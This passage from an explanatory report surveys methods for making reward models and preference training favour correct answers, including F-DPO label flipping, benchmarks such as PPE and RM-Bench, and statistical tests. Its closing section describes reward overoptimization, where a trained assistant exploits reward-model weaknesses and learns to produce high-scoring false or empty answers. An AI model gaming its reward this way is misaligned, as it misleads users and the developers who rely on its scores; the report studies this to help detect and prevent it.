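With ten raters and equal starting scores, the method succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when reversed raters were in the majority. The shared reward model connects the raters' labels, so the method does not need several people to judge the same pair and would suit preference data with only one label per pair.

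Hosseini and colleagues then used TriTrust to train simulated robots, with three reliable raters and one who always reversed their answers. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when it trained on the true reward. The best of three other methods reached about half of TriTrust's success rate, and the other two stayed near zero. A reversed rater could be more useful than one who guessed. On a walking task with 500 comparisons and five raters, two reliable and three guessing, replacing one guesser with a reversed rater raised the average reward from 263 to 533.

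Lay raters are unlikely to be wrong about everything in this way. The typical rater in the 1,000-pair example would get positive trust, so the method would not reverse their labels on confident-error pairs. In a similar simulated case, one of the four raters answered in reverse only some of the time. That rater's trust ended near zero or slightly positive, so the method largely ignored their labels instead of reversing them. Hosseini and colleagues recognise that a single trust value cannot represent a rater whose reliability depends on the context.

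Giving each rater a separate trust value for each type of pair would allow the weights of 1.39 and −0.41, but it would also create a separate sign ambiguity for each type. Among confident-error pairs, 60% of the labels favour the false answer, so a method that starts by following the majority would arrive at positive trust and the wrong ranking. The labels alone are not enough to determine that trust should be negative. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that future work could use outside reference points to determine the direction of the reward, and for factual questions these could be gold labels.

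## Training with correctness information

A method that learns only from preference labels cannot detect that raters are usually wrong about confident-error pairs, so researchers have added correctness information to training. Some estimate how much to trust each judgment, some reverse labels that favour false answers, and some improve the example answers that a model learns from. The most detailed results come from reversing labels, although an AI model, not an expert, judged which answers were false.

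### Estimating the reliability of each judgment

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, trace such biases largely to raters, who may lack the knowledge, time or impartiality to judge answers as they would like. Developers can ask only easy questions, give raters an AI assistant, or let an AI do most of the judging. Singhal and colleagues instead adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is expected to match the rater's real preferences. They tested this where raters were likely to be unreliable, and the resulting models gave factuality more weight than those from existing methods. A journal version,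 *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models*, appeared in 2025.

A simple version of this adjustment gives each judgment, rather than each rater, its own multiplier θ on the score difference. A developer could set θ from raters' results on gold questions of the same type, the time they spent, or their stated confidence. A judgment on an easy question about a date would get a θ near 1, while a judgment on a long answer about drug interactions would get a θ near 0.

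Whether this helps depends on what the reward model can learn from one type of pair and apply to another. Suppose the model in the 1,000-pair example scores answers on only two features, adding *a* points if an answer is correct and *b* points if it sounds more confident than the other answer. In plain pairs, both answers sound equally confident, so the raters' 80% accuracy gives *a* = 1.39. In confident-error pairs, the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's is *a* − *b*. Raters choose the correct answer 40% of the time, which gives *b* = 1.79.

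| Treatment of confident-error pairs | Points for correctness | Points for tone | Correct answer's lead in these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 1.39 | 1.79 | −0.41 |
| θ = 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.20 | −0.81 |
| θ = 0 (ignored) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Labels reversed | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

Halving θ widens the false answer's lead, just as the loss corrected for random errors did. Setting θ to zero removes the only evidence in favour of a confident tone, so b stays at zero if it started there. The model then ranks all the confident-error pairs correctly, using what it learned from the plain pairs.

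That last result depends on a reward model that can distinguish correct answers from false ones. If the model has not learned the right drug dose, ignoring the raters leaves it with no basis for choosing between the answers. Giving factuality more weight may also not change the ranking. Tone counts for 1.79 points in these pairs, so raising the points for correctness from 1.39 to 1.70 would still leave every false answer ahead.

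### How F-DPO reverses labels

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) labels the answers rather than the raters. In the paper's example, a question about the capital of Australia, a rater may prefer an answer that confidently names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to one that just says Canberra. Ordinary DPO would then train the model towards the Sydney answer.

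Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a number h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination, the usual term for something false that a model has made up. It then computes

Δh = h(rejected) − h(preferred).

If Δh is negative, the rater preferred a false answer to a true one, and F-DPO swaps the two. It then adds a margin to every pair with one true and one false answer.

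| Rater preferred | Rater rejected | What F-DPO does |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Keeps the label and adds the margin |
| False | True | Reverses the label and adds the margin |
| True | True | Uses ordinary DPO |
| False | False | Uses ordinary DPO |

The rater's preference therefore decides only between answers with the same factuality label. This is close to Coyne's recommendation to handle correctness and taste separately, except that correctness always takes priority. An answer with one wrong date ranks below even a very unhelpful answer that has no errors.

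To see what the margin does, let m be the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one since training began. The DPO loss is −log σ(βm), and F-DPO changes it to

loss = −log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh)).

The main experiments use λ = 100. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the margin subtracts 10 points from the true answer's lead. Under ordinary DPO, a pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training and 0.12 once the true answer leads by two points. With the margin, both weights are above 0.999. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the lead reaches 10 points, at m = 100, where the odds of the true answer over the false one have grown by a factor of e^100. This is less extreme than it looks because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, and each needs to change only a little.

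Like ordinary DPO, this loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so a model can reduce it by making the false answer much less likely without making the true one more likely.

### How accurate the factuality labels must be

Reversing a label does harm if the factuality labels are wrong. Suppose exactly one answer in a pair is correct, raters choose it with probability a, and a checker labels each answer correctly with probability q, independently of the other answer and of the raters. If the checker gets both answers right, the final label is right. If it gets both wrong, the final label is wrong. If it gets only one right, it gives both answers the same label and the rater's choice stands. The final label is therefore right with probability

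q² + 2q(1 − q)a.

The table applies this to the 1,000 pairs.

| Checker's accuracy on each answer | Plain pairs correct | Confident-error pairs correct | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| 60% | 74% | 55% | 67% |
| 75% | 86% | 71% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

A checker that is right 60% of the time improves the confident-error pairs but worsens the plain pairs, where raters are more accurate. It improves the plain pairs only if it is right on more than two-thirds of the answers. Errors in gold labels therefore matter more when the developer uses those labels to reverse preference labels than when the developer uses them only to measure an error rate.

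The checker may miss confident errors too. Suppose that in confident-error pairs it correctly identifies 90% of true answers but only 30% of false ones. The share of correct labels on those pairs still rises from 40% to 53%. This changes the ranking, since a flexible reward model gives the higher score to whichever answer has more than half the labels. However, the correct answer would lead by only 0.14 points, and even this lead could disappear if the checker mostly missed the same errors as the raters.

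### Results on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues started from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs whose labels came from both people and AI judges. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated. The researchers then had a language model insert plausible false claims into correct answers, and balanced the combinations of factual and hallucinated answers. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

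They trained seven open-weight, instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using ordinary DPO and F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10 for factuality, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. These tests measure accuracy more directly than those of Cao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, which mainly measured wins in overall quality.

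| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than ordinary DPO on every model, and on Qwen3-8B its rate was less than a third of ordinary DPO's. F-DPO did not consistently improve on the original models, although the paper says it did. Gemma-2-2B produced more hallucinations after training than before, and its average factuality score fell from 7.50 to 7.30. Gemma-2-9B hardly changed.

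Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate on five of the seven models. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 prompts. If so, the rises on Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are 28 and 22 prompts, which is about as small as a rise can be and still be unlikely to be due to chance. The other three rises are between 4 and 16 prompts. On two of those three, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, the average factuality score rose slightly even though more answers scored below 5.

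The data may also have made ordinary DPO look worse than it usually is. The researchers balanced the combinations of true and false answers before they reversed any labels, so pairs in which the preferred answer was false may have been more common than in ordinary preference data. The comparison between the two methods still shows the effect of correcting such pairs, but the figures are a poor guide to how much damage uncorrected lay ratings do in practice.

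Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more because they have more knowledge for the training to draw out. F-DPO produced 90% fewer hallucinations than ordinary DPO on the 14-billion-parameter model and 25% fewer on the smallest Llama. But it produced only 26% fewer on Gemma-2-9B, which is larger than three of the models that improved much more. A model's family seems to matter at least as much as its size.

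### What flipping and the margin each contribute

On five of the models, the researchers also tested label flipping and the margin separately.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
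| Gemma-2-9B | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.068 |

Flipping alone lowered the hallucination rate on all five models, by 3.7 percentage points on average. This brought four of them below their rates before training and the fifth, Llama-3-8B, back to about where it started. The margin alone lowered the rate by 7.0 points on average, and the two together lowered it by 12.1. Gemma-2-9B was again the exception, since flipping alone did slightly better than the full method. In the paper's margin-only column, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B have the same hallucination rate, factuality score and win rate, which may be a copying error.

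The margin-only version does well even though the wrong labels are still in the data. Chaduvula and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to noisy labels, but the formula suggests a more specific explanation. When the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, Δh is −1, so the formula adds the margin to the false answer's lead instead of subtracting it. With β = 0.1 and λ = 100, such a pair starts with less than a ten-thousandth of its usual weight. If the researchers applied the formula as written, the margin-only version in effect deleted the misordered pairs and roughly doubled the initial weight of the correctly ordered ones.

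On this reading, the experiment compares two ways to treat a label that favours a false answer. Deleting the label only stops the model from learning to prefer that answer, while reversing it also teaches the model to prefer the correct one. Going from the margin alone to the full method lowered the hallucination rate on all five models by 2 to 8 points, a gain that positive weights could not have produced. This is the paper's best evidence that reversing labels works better than dropping them.

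Chaduvula and colleagues also removed the about 10,000 pairs in which both answers were false. F-DPO keeps the original preference in these pairs, so it could teach a model to prefer the more persuasive of two false answers. Without the pairs, the hallucination rate rose on three models and fell on two. They conclude that keeping the pairs gives better results, citing Qwen2.5-14B, whose hallucination rate was 0.008 with the pairs and 0.024 without. But the evidence is mixed, because the average factuality score was higher without the pairs on four of the five models, including Qwen2.5-14B.

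### A shared judge and an outside test

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. If it mistakes a false claim for a true one, it will label answers containing the claim as factual, F-DPO will train the model to prefer them, and GPT-4o-mini will then score the model's answers highly. The measured hallucination rate can therefore fall further than the real one. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the trained model may share such failures. They compared some of GPT-4o-mini's scores with human judgments and found a correlation of 0.8. This supports using it as a rough measure, but the overall correlation can be high even if GPT-4o-mini consistently accepts a few kinds of false claim, and training would push a model towards making those claims.

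As a check that does not depend on GPT-4o-mini, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first column below shows how often a model gives the one correct option a higher probability than any other option. The second shows how much of its probability goes to true options when there are several.

| Training | Single correct answer | Several true answers |
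|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.472 | 0.362 |
| F-DPO | 0.585 | 0.531 |
| Example answers | 0.371 | 0.286 |
| Factual example answers | 0.393 | 0.296 |
| Factual example answers, then F-DPO | 0.561 | 0.515 |

F-DPO clearly improved both TruthfulQA measures, so the gain did not come only from matching GPT-4o-mini's judgments. It removed about one in six of the original model's wrong choices on TruthfulQA, compared with nearly nine in ten of its hallucinations on the researchers' own test. The two reductions are not directly comparable, because the questions differ and choosing an option is not the same as writing an answer. TruthfulQA still gives the safer estimate of what a developer could expect on new material, although the result covers only one model, the one with the fewest hallucinations after F-DPO.

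With ordinary DPO, the score fell from 0.500 to 0.472, a difference of 14 questions. A drop this small could be due to chance, and the other measure rose slightly.

### Building preferences from factuality

F-DPO corrects some existing preferences, while other methods build pairs whose labels reflect factuality from the start. In their review of earlier work, Chaduvula and colleagues describe FactTune (2024), which ranks answers by factuality and trains a model to avoid the less factual ones. FLAME, from the same year, has several training stages and uses separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. Separate rewards let a developer decide how much accuracy to give up for helpfulness, a tradeoff that F-DPO's flipping rule doesn't allow. Another approach has the model evaluate its own answers, which avoids outside checks but cannot correct errors in the model's own knowledge.

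Partly true answers are a problem for all these methods. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so raising it makes every sentence more likely, including any false one. Suppose the preferred answer has nine true sentences and one false one, and the rejected answer has five of each. The label is right, but training on it also reinforces the false sentence. Mask-DPO, also from 2024, uses finer labels to reduce the influence of hallucinated content within an answer. This avoids reinforcing the false sentence but requires checking each part of every answer.

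F-DPO's single label per answer takes less work to collect but is less detailed. In the same example, both answers would count as hallucinated, and the rater's preference would stand. This helps if the rater noticed which answer had fewer errors, but does harm if the rater preferred the more confident one. Chaduvula and colleagues list partly correct answers, missing caveats and misleading but technically true statements among the things their labels cannot capture.

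### Cleaning data by the cause of error

Some doubtful preference labels involve no factual error, so a developer might want to know why a label is wrong before changing it. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared human preference labels with the verdicts of several reward models that they treated as gold. More than 25% of the data showed low or no agreement with those models. The researchers identified six causes of unreliable labels and designed a method called source-aware cleaning to address them. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons.

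Knowing the cause lets a developer reverse a label after a misclick, for example, but drop it if neither answer was acceptable. The weak point is the use of reward models as the standard of comparison. They learn from human preferences, so several of them may favor a false answer for the same reason that raters did. A cleaning method guided by such models would keep the shared errors and flag the labels of raters who noticed them. The 77% also includes ties. If 40% of comparisons were ties, for example, the model would have won 37% and lost 23%. A win in overall quality also need not mean a more accurate answer.

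### Improving the examples instead

Before preference training, developers usually train a model on demonstrations, which are example answers for it to imitate. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied which stage works better when the people supervising it are unreliable. They used small language models and people working under time limits to simulate poor demonstrations and comparisons. Under these conditions, improving the demonstrations was more useful than preference training. In their method, a model writes an alternative to each existing demonstration, raters compare the two, and the preferred version is used in the next round of training.

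One possible reason is that preference training can turn a modest majority for a false answer into near certainty, while imitation reproduces raters' errors at about the rate they make them. A model that imitates examples learns roughly how often each answer occurs, so if it trains on the answers that raters preferred in confident-error pairs, it will give the correct answer about 40% of the time. Preference training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(r/β). In confident-error pairs the false answer leads by 0.41 points, so with β = 0.1 its odds grow by a factor of about 58. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would then give the correct one less than 2% of the time.

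Refining demonstrations still depends on the raters. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct and so are 60% of the model's alternatives, independently of each other. Both are correct in 36% of cases, and only one is in 48%. If raters pick the correct one 80% of the time, 74% of the next set of demonstrations will be correct. If they pick it only 40% of the time, as with confident errors, 55% will be. Correctness falls much more slowly than in preference training, but further rounds would lower it more.

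On TruthfulQA, training Qwen2.5-14B on example answers lowered its accuracy from 0.500 to 0.371, and choosing only factual examples raised this to just 0.393. This need not conflict with the earlier finding. Qwen2.5-14B had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, so imitating someone else's answers may have done more harm than good, and the TruthfulQA result does not come from repeated refinement. It shows that training on correct examples alone may fail to make a capable model choose correct answers, even when training on correct preferences succeeds.

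### Costs in helpfulness, length and detail

If every answer with an error ranks below every answer without one, a model can do well by writing less. Suppose each factual claim has a 2% chance of being false. An answer with 5 claims then has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has about a 45% chance. When only one of the two contains an error, it is the longer one about 89% of the time. F-DPO would label the shorter answer as better in all those cases, even though each claim in either answer is equally likely to be true. Scoring the share of claims that are true would remove this bias, but it would also make one dangerous error in a long answer look minor.

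Chaduvula and colleagues report that F-DPO generally preserved or improved helpfulness, except in Qwen3-8B, which became slightly less helpful and had the largest drop in hallucinations. They suggest that extreme training for factuality may suppress well-written but uncertain answers. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B's answers overlapped slightly less with the reference answers after F-DPO than before, which they attribute to more cautious and concise answers. Training on factual examples had the opposite effect, with more overlap but fewer correct choices, and they suspect that it encouraged unnecessarily detailed answers.

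Losing some detail is acceptable when the detail was invented. A patient is better off with a short, correct answer about a dose than with a long one that contains a false claim. For stories or brainstorming, training with the same labels would penalise invention the user asked for. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore recommend F-DPO for factual and safety-critical uses but not for creative writing. A developer who trains one assistant for all these purposes would have to decide for each prompt whether factuality should override the rater's preference.

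### The price of expert labels

None of these experiments compares lay and expert correctness labels on the same pairs in medicine or law. Wen and colleagues trained on correctness labels from careful readers and automatic tests, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues varied their annotators' tools, not their expertise. Correctness labels are easiest to obtain in programming, because a thorough set of tests can check any number of answers with almost no extra work, while in medicine and law someone usually has to read each answer.

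The F-DPO experiments give some idea of how much reading that would take. Qwen2.5-14B had a hallucination rate of 0.050 when trained on a quarter of the data, or about 11,000 pairs, and 0.012 when trained on half. Training on all the data also gave 0.012 in that set of runs. If an expert needed five minutes for each answer, labelling both answers in every pair of the quarter-size set would take about 1,900 hours. At the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues offered their specialists, it would cost around $470,000.

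A developer who wants only to reverse labels can spend less, since a label needs reversing only if the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true. Experts can check the preferred answer first and read the other only if they find an error. If raters prefer a false answer in 36% of pairs, as in the 1,000-pair example, experts check an average of 1.36 answers per pair instead of 2, and the cost falls to about $320,000. Using the margin would still require labels for both answers, but it reduced hallucinations more than reversing labels did in most of these experiments.

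## Testing whether the reward model became more accurate

Expert labels are expensive, but a developer who uses them all for training has none left to test whether the training worked. Held-out lay ratings cannot replace them, because they contain the same mistakes as the training data. In the 1,000-pair example, a reward model trained on single lay ratings ranks the correct answer first in 60% of pairs and agrees with a new lay rater on 72%. A model that was right about every pair would agree with that rater on only 64%, so it would score eight points lower when tested on lay ratings.

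### Building the test set

The test should use only pairs that have expert or mechanically checked labels and were not used in calibration. This excludes pairs used as gold questions, to estimate raters' reliability or to decide which labels to flip. All pairs from one prompt should go either to calibration or to the test, because a model may otherwise learn the right answer from a similar pair.

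Confident-error pairs need a separate score because an overall average can hide poor results on them. But the false answer in these pairs always sounds more confident, so a model could get them all right just by scoring the more hesitant answer higher. The developer therefore also needs pairs in which both answers sound equally confident, and pairs in which the correct answer sounds more confident. If the model has only switched from rewarding confidence to rewarding hesitancy, its accuracy will rise on the confident-error pairs and fall on the pairs where the correct answer sounds more confident.

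A practical way to build all three groups is to write an assured and a hesitant version of each answer, both stating the same facts. Each original pair then gives four combinations of tone. An expert should confirm that the rewriting did not change the facts.

Length and formatting need the same care. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five features that a program can count: characters, paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. The developer can check that correct and false answers have similar averages on each. In the maths problems of RewardBench, an early and widely used test of reward models, the preferred solution often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after a heading, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). A reward model can therefore pass by recognising the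 box.

It also helps if the same AI model writes both answers, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. Familiarity with one model's style was associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but with 4% to 16% for some models.

### Comparing the two models on the same pairs

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on the original ratings and another on the calibrated ratings, keeping everything else the same. Both models then score the same 200 held-out confident-error pairs.

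| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 68 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 90 |

The new model corrects 30 mistakes and makes 12 new ones. Accuracy rises from 40% to 49%, a net gain of 9 points. McNemar's test shows whether a gain like this could be luck. It ignores the 158 pairs on which the models are both right or both wrong, because these say nothing about which model is better. If calibration had no effect, each of the other 42 pairs would be equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake. With b corrections and c new mistakes, the statistic is

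(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 42 = 7.7.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. An exact version of the test, which treats the 42 pairs as coin tosses, gives a probability of 0.8% for a split at least this uneven. The 95% margin of error for the net gain, with n pairs in all, is

1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

or 6.2 points. The true gain therefore probably lies between 3 and 15 points. If the developer had tested the models on two separate sets of 200 pairs, the margin would have been 9.7 points, too wide to rule out no gain at all. Even after a gain that passes the test, the new model still prefers the false answer in 51% of these pairs.

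Training can change many answers without improving overall accuracy. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used McNemar's exact test on assistants trained to be more factual. One method's final training stage corrected 38 answers to TruthfulQA questions but made 42 correct answers wrong. The McNemar statistic is 0.2, so there is no sign of a real change in either direction, though reporting only the 38 corrections would have made the training look effective.

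McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of test pairs, but not for chance differences between training runs. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. A developer should train several models on each version of the ratings and check that the gain appears in most of the comparisons. If calibration also dropped some pairs, the developer should train a third set of models on the original ratings with the same number of pairs removed at random, to tell whether the gain came from the correctness labels or from the smaller dataset.

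The average gain can also come from a single subject. Suppose half of the 200 pairs are about medicine and half are about law, and the gold labels used for calibration covered medicine but not law. The new model might correct 26 mistakes and make 4 new ones in medicine, but correct 4 and make 8 new ones in law. Its accuracy would then rise by 22 percentage points in medicine and fall by 4 in law. The fall is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement carried over to law.

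Finally, the test should include pairs in which both answers are correct, where calibration ought to change little. Experts have to identify these pairs, because disagreement among raters does not show that both answers are correct. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined repeated ratings of the same answers in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. Raters differed by two points or more almost as often on correctness (42% of answers) as on helpfulness (43%).

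### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Public benchmarks can supplement a developer's own test set. Of these, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), most directly separates accuracy from agreement with users, by scoring a reward model separately on correctness and human preference.

The preference half consists of 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The votes came from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. For the correctness half, Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing benchmarks on general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and following instructions. For each of 2,555 prompts, they collected 32 answers from one of four models, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. They mostly left out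 prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. The wrong answers contain errors the models made on their own, so a reward model cannot succeed by learning to spot planted mistakes.

Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model in 2024, chose the correct answer in 69% of pairs overall but only 59% in graduate-level science. Guessing would score 50%, and a baseline that rewards length scored 46% overall and 31% in programming. Wang and colleagues' more recent table includes both halves of PPE.

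| Reward model or judge | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| DRM-Multi-8B | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 63.1% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.2% | 64.1% |

The last two rows show why the scores should stay separate. A developer who switched from FsfairX to OffsetBias would get a model four points worse at predicting users' votes but three points better at finding the correct answer. The two scores do not have to conflict, since the model in the top row leads on both.

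PPE also includes data on results after training, which most benchmarks lacked at the time. Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to select preferred and rejected answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of selections with DPO. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting assistants and three unmodified models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes in six days. The nine assistants earned ratings between 1172 and 1216, and four of them rated no higher than the original Llama 3.1 8B, which earned 1178.

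PPE scores had a correlation of 0.77 with these ratings, but with only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy on the human-preference pairs predicted the ratings best, and a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted them better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that an assistant can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area during training.

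Correctness scores predicted the ratings less well than preference scores did. InternLM2-20B, for example, scored 63% on correctness and its smaller 7B version scored 60%, but the assistant trained with the 20B model earned a rating of 1173, while the one trained with the 7B model earned 1204. This is weak evidence against the correctness scores, because the ratings came from users' votes and nobody checked whether the assistants' answers were true. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the preference scores became slightly less predictive and the correctness scores did not. There is therefore better evidence that PPE predicts popularity than that it predicts truthfulness. Its correctness half also consists of exam-style questions, code and instructions that a program can check, so it does not test long answers about a patient's medication.

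### Benchmarks of factuality and style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies the crossed design described above to length and formatting. GPT-4o wrote correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. For general chat questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. Comparing every style of correct answer with every style of incorrect answer gives nine combinations. In the "easy" third, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In the "normal" third, the styles match, and in the "hard" third, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

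In one example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave a correct one-sentence answer 4.48 points and the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
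|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best average but did worse than guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. SOLAR had the opposite bias. A developer who tested only hard pairs would conclude that SOLAR was 23 points more accurate than Skywork, although it was 7 points less accurate when the styles matched. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) likewise notes that a reward model that relies on content should score well on all three parts.

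*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mostly from user prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used, includes a factuality subset of 475 items. In each item, a reward model must pick the one accurate answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best judge at publication scored 87.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%. Two language models had to agree on the accuracy labels, and the researchers spot-checked them. A developer who used the same models to flip training labels would repeat F-DPO's shared-judge problem.

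Another subset tests whether a reward model strongly prefers one correct answer over another that is equally correct. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. For document-length answers, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points to Long-form RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model's judgment changes with an answer's length and with where an error occurs.

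Scores have risen quickly. The figures below come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which presents a method for turning general language models into judges. JudgeBench, in the last column, contains difficult pairs with objectively correct answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Reward model or judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
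| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% |

The best average on RM-Bench in 2024 was 70.1%, so the leading reward models are now far less affected by differences in length and formatting, at least on the benchmark's pairs.

### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Some of that progress may not carry over to new pairs. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels by comparing the answers of 114 models. For each item they fitted a curve of the form

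P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's general ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the curve turns, and c and d are its values for very weak and very strong models. They flagged an item if the curve fitted better with d = 0 than with d = 1, which means that stronger models were more likely to reject the official answer. According to GPT-5.4, which served as the reviewer, 81% of flagged items had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of the others.

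The method flagged 10% of the factuality items in RewardBench 2 and 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench. In many RM-Bench cases, the official answer was so short that a detailed answer with a small error was arguably better, so the label penalises a reasonable judgment about usefulness. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the method can also flag a correctly labelled item when strong models share a plausible misconception. An expert should therefore review flagged items before anyone changes them.

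Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the leaders in the table above, agreed with the suspect labels on 78% of flagged preference items, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them. They could not tell which, because the training data is not public. Either way, its score probably overstates how well it would do on unseen pairs, and a private test set is a better guide.

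### Checking the assistant after training

A fixed test set contains answers that existing models wrote. During training, the assistant writes new answers and shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highest. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of false answer, the assistant will learn to produce such answers, even if they were rare to begin with.

Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers to a prompt contain a false claim, and the reward model scores those answers one point above all the others. A test on randomly chosen answers would hardly reveal this error. But if the reward model picks the best of 32 answers, it will pick one with the false claim whenever there is one, which has a 1 − 0.99³², or 28%, chance of happening. Under the earlier formula for the best possible trained model, RLHF with β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers containing the false claim from 1% to more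 than 99%. Real training usually stops well short of this, but it also makes the false claim more common.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes the general pattern of overoptimization, in which an assistant's true quality falls while its reward-model score keeps rising. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the model named none and repeated phrases about ensuring transparency and integrity. The reward model used in training scored this response 7.1, while a separate reward model that stood in for true quality scored it −0.9.

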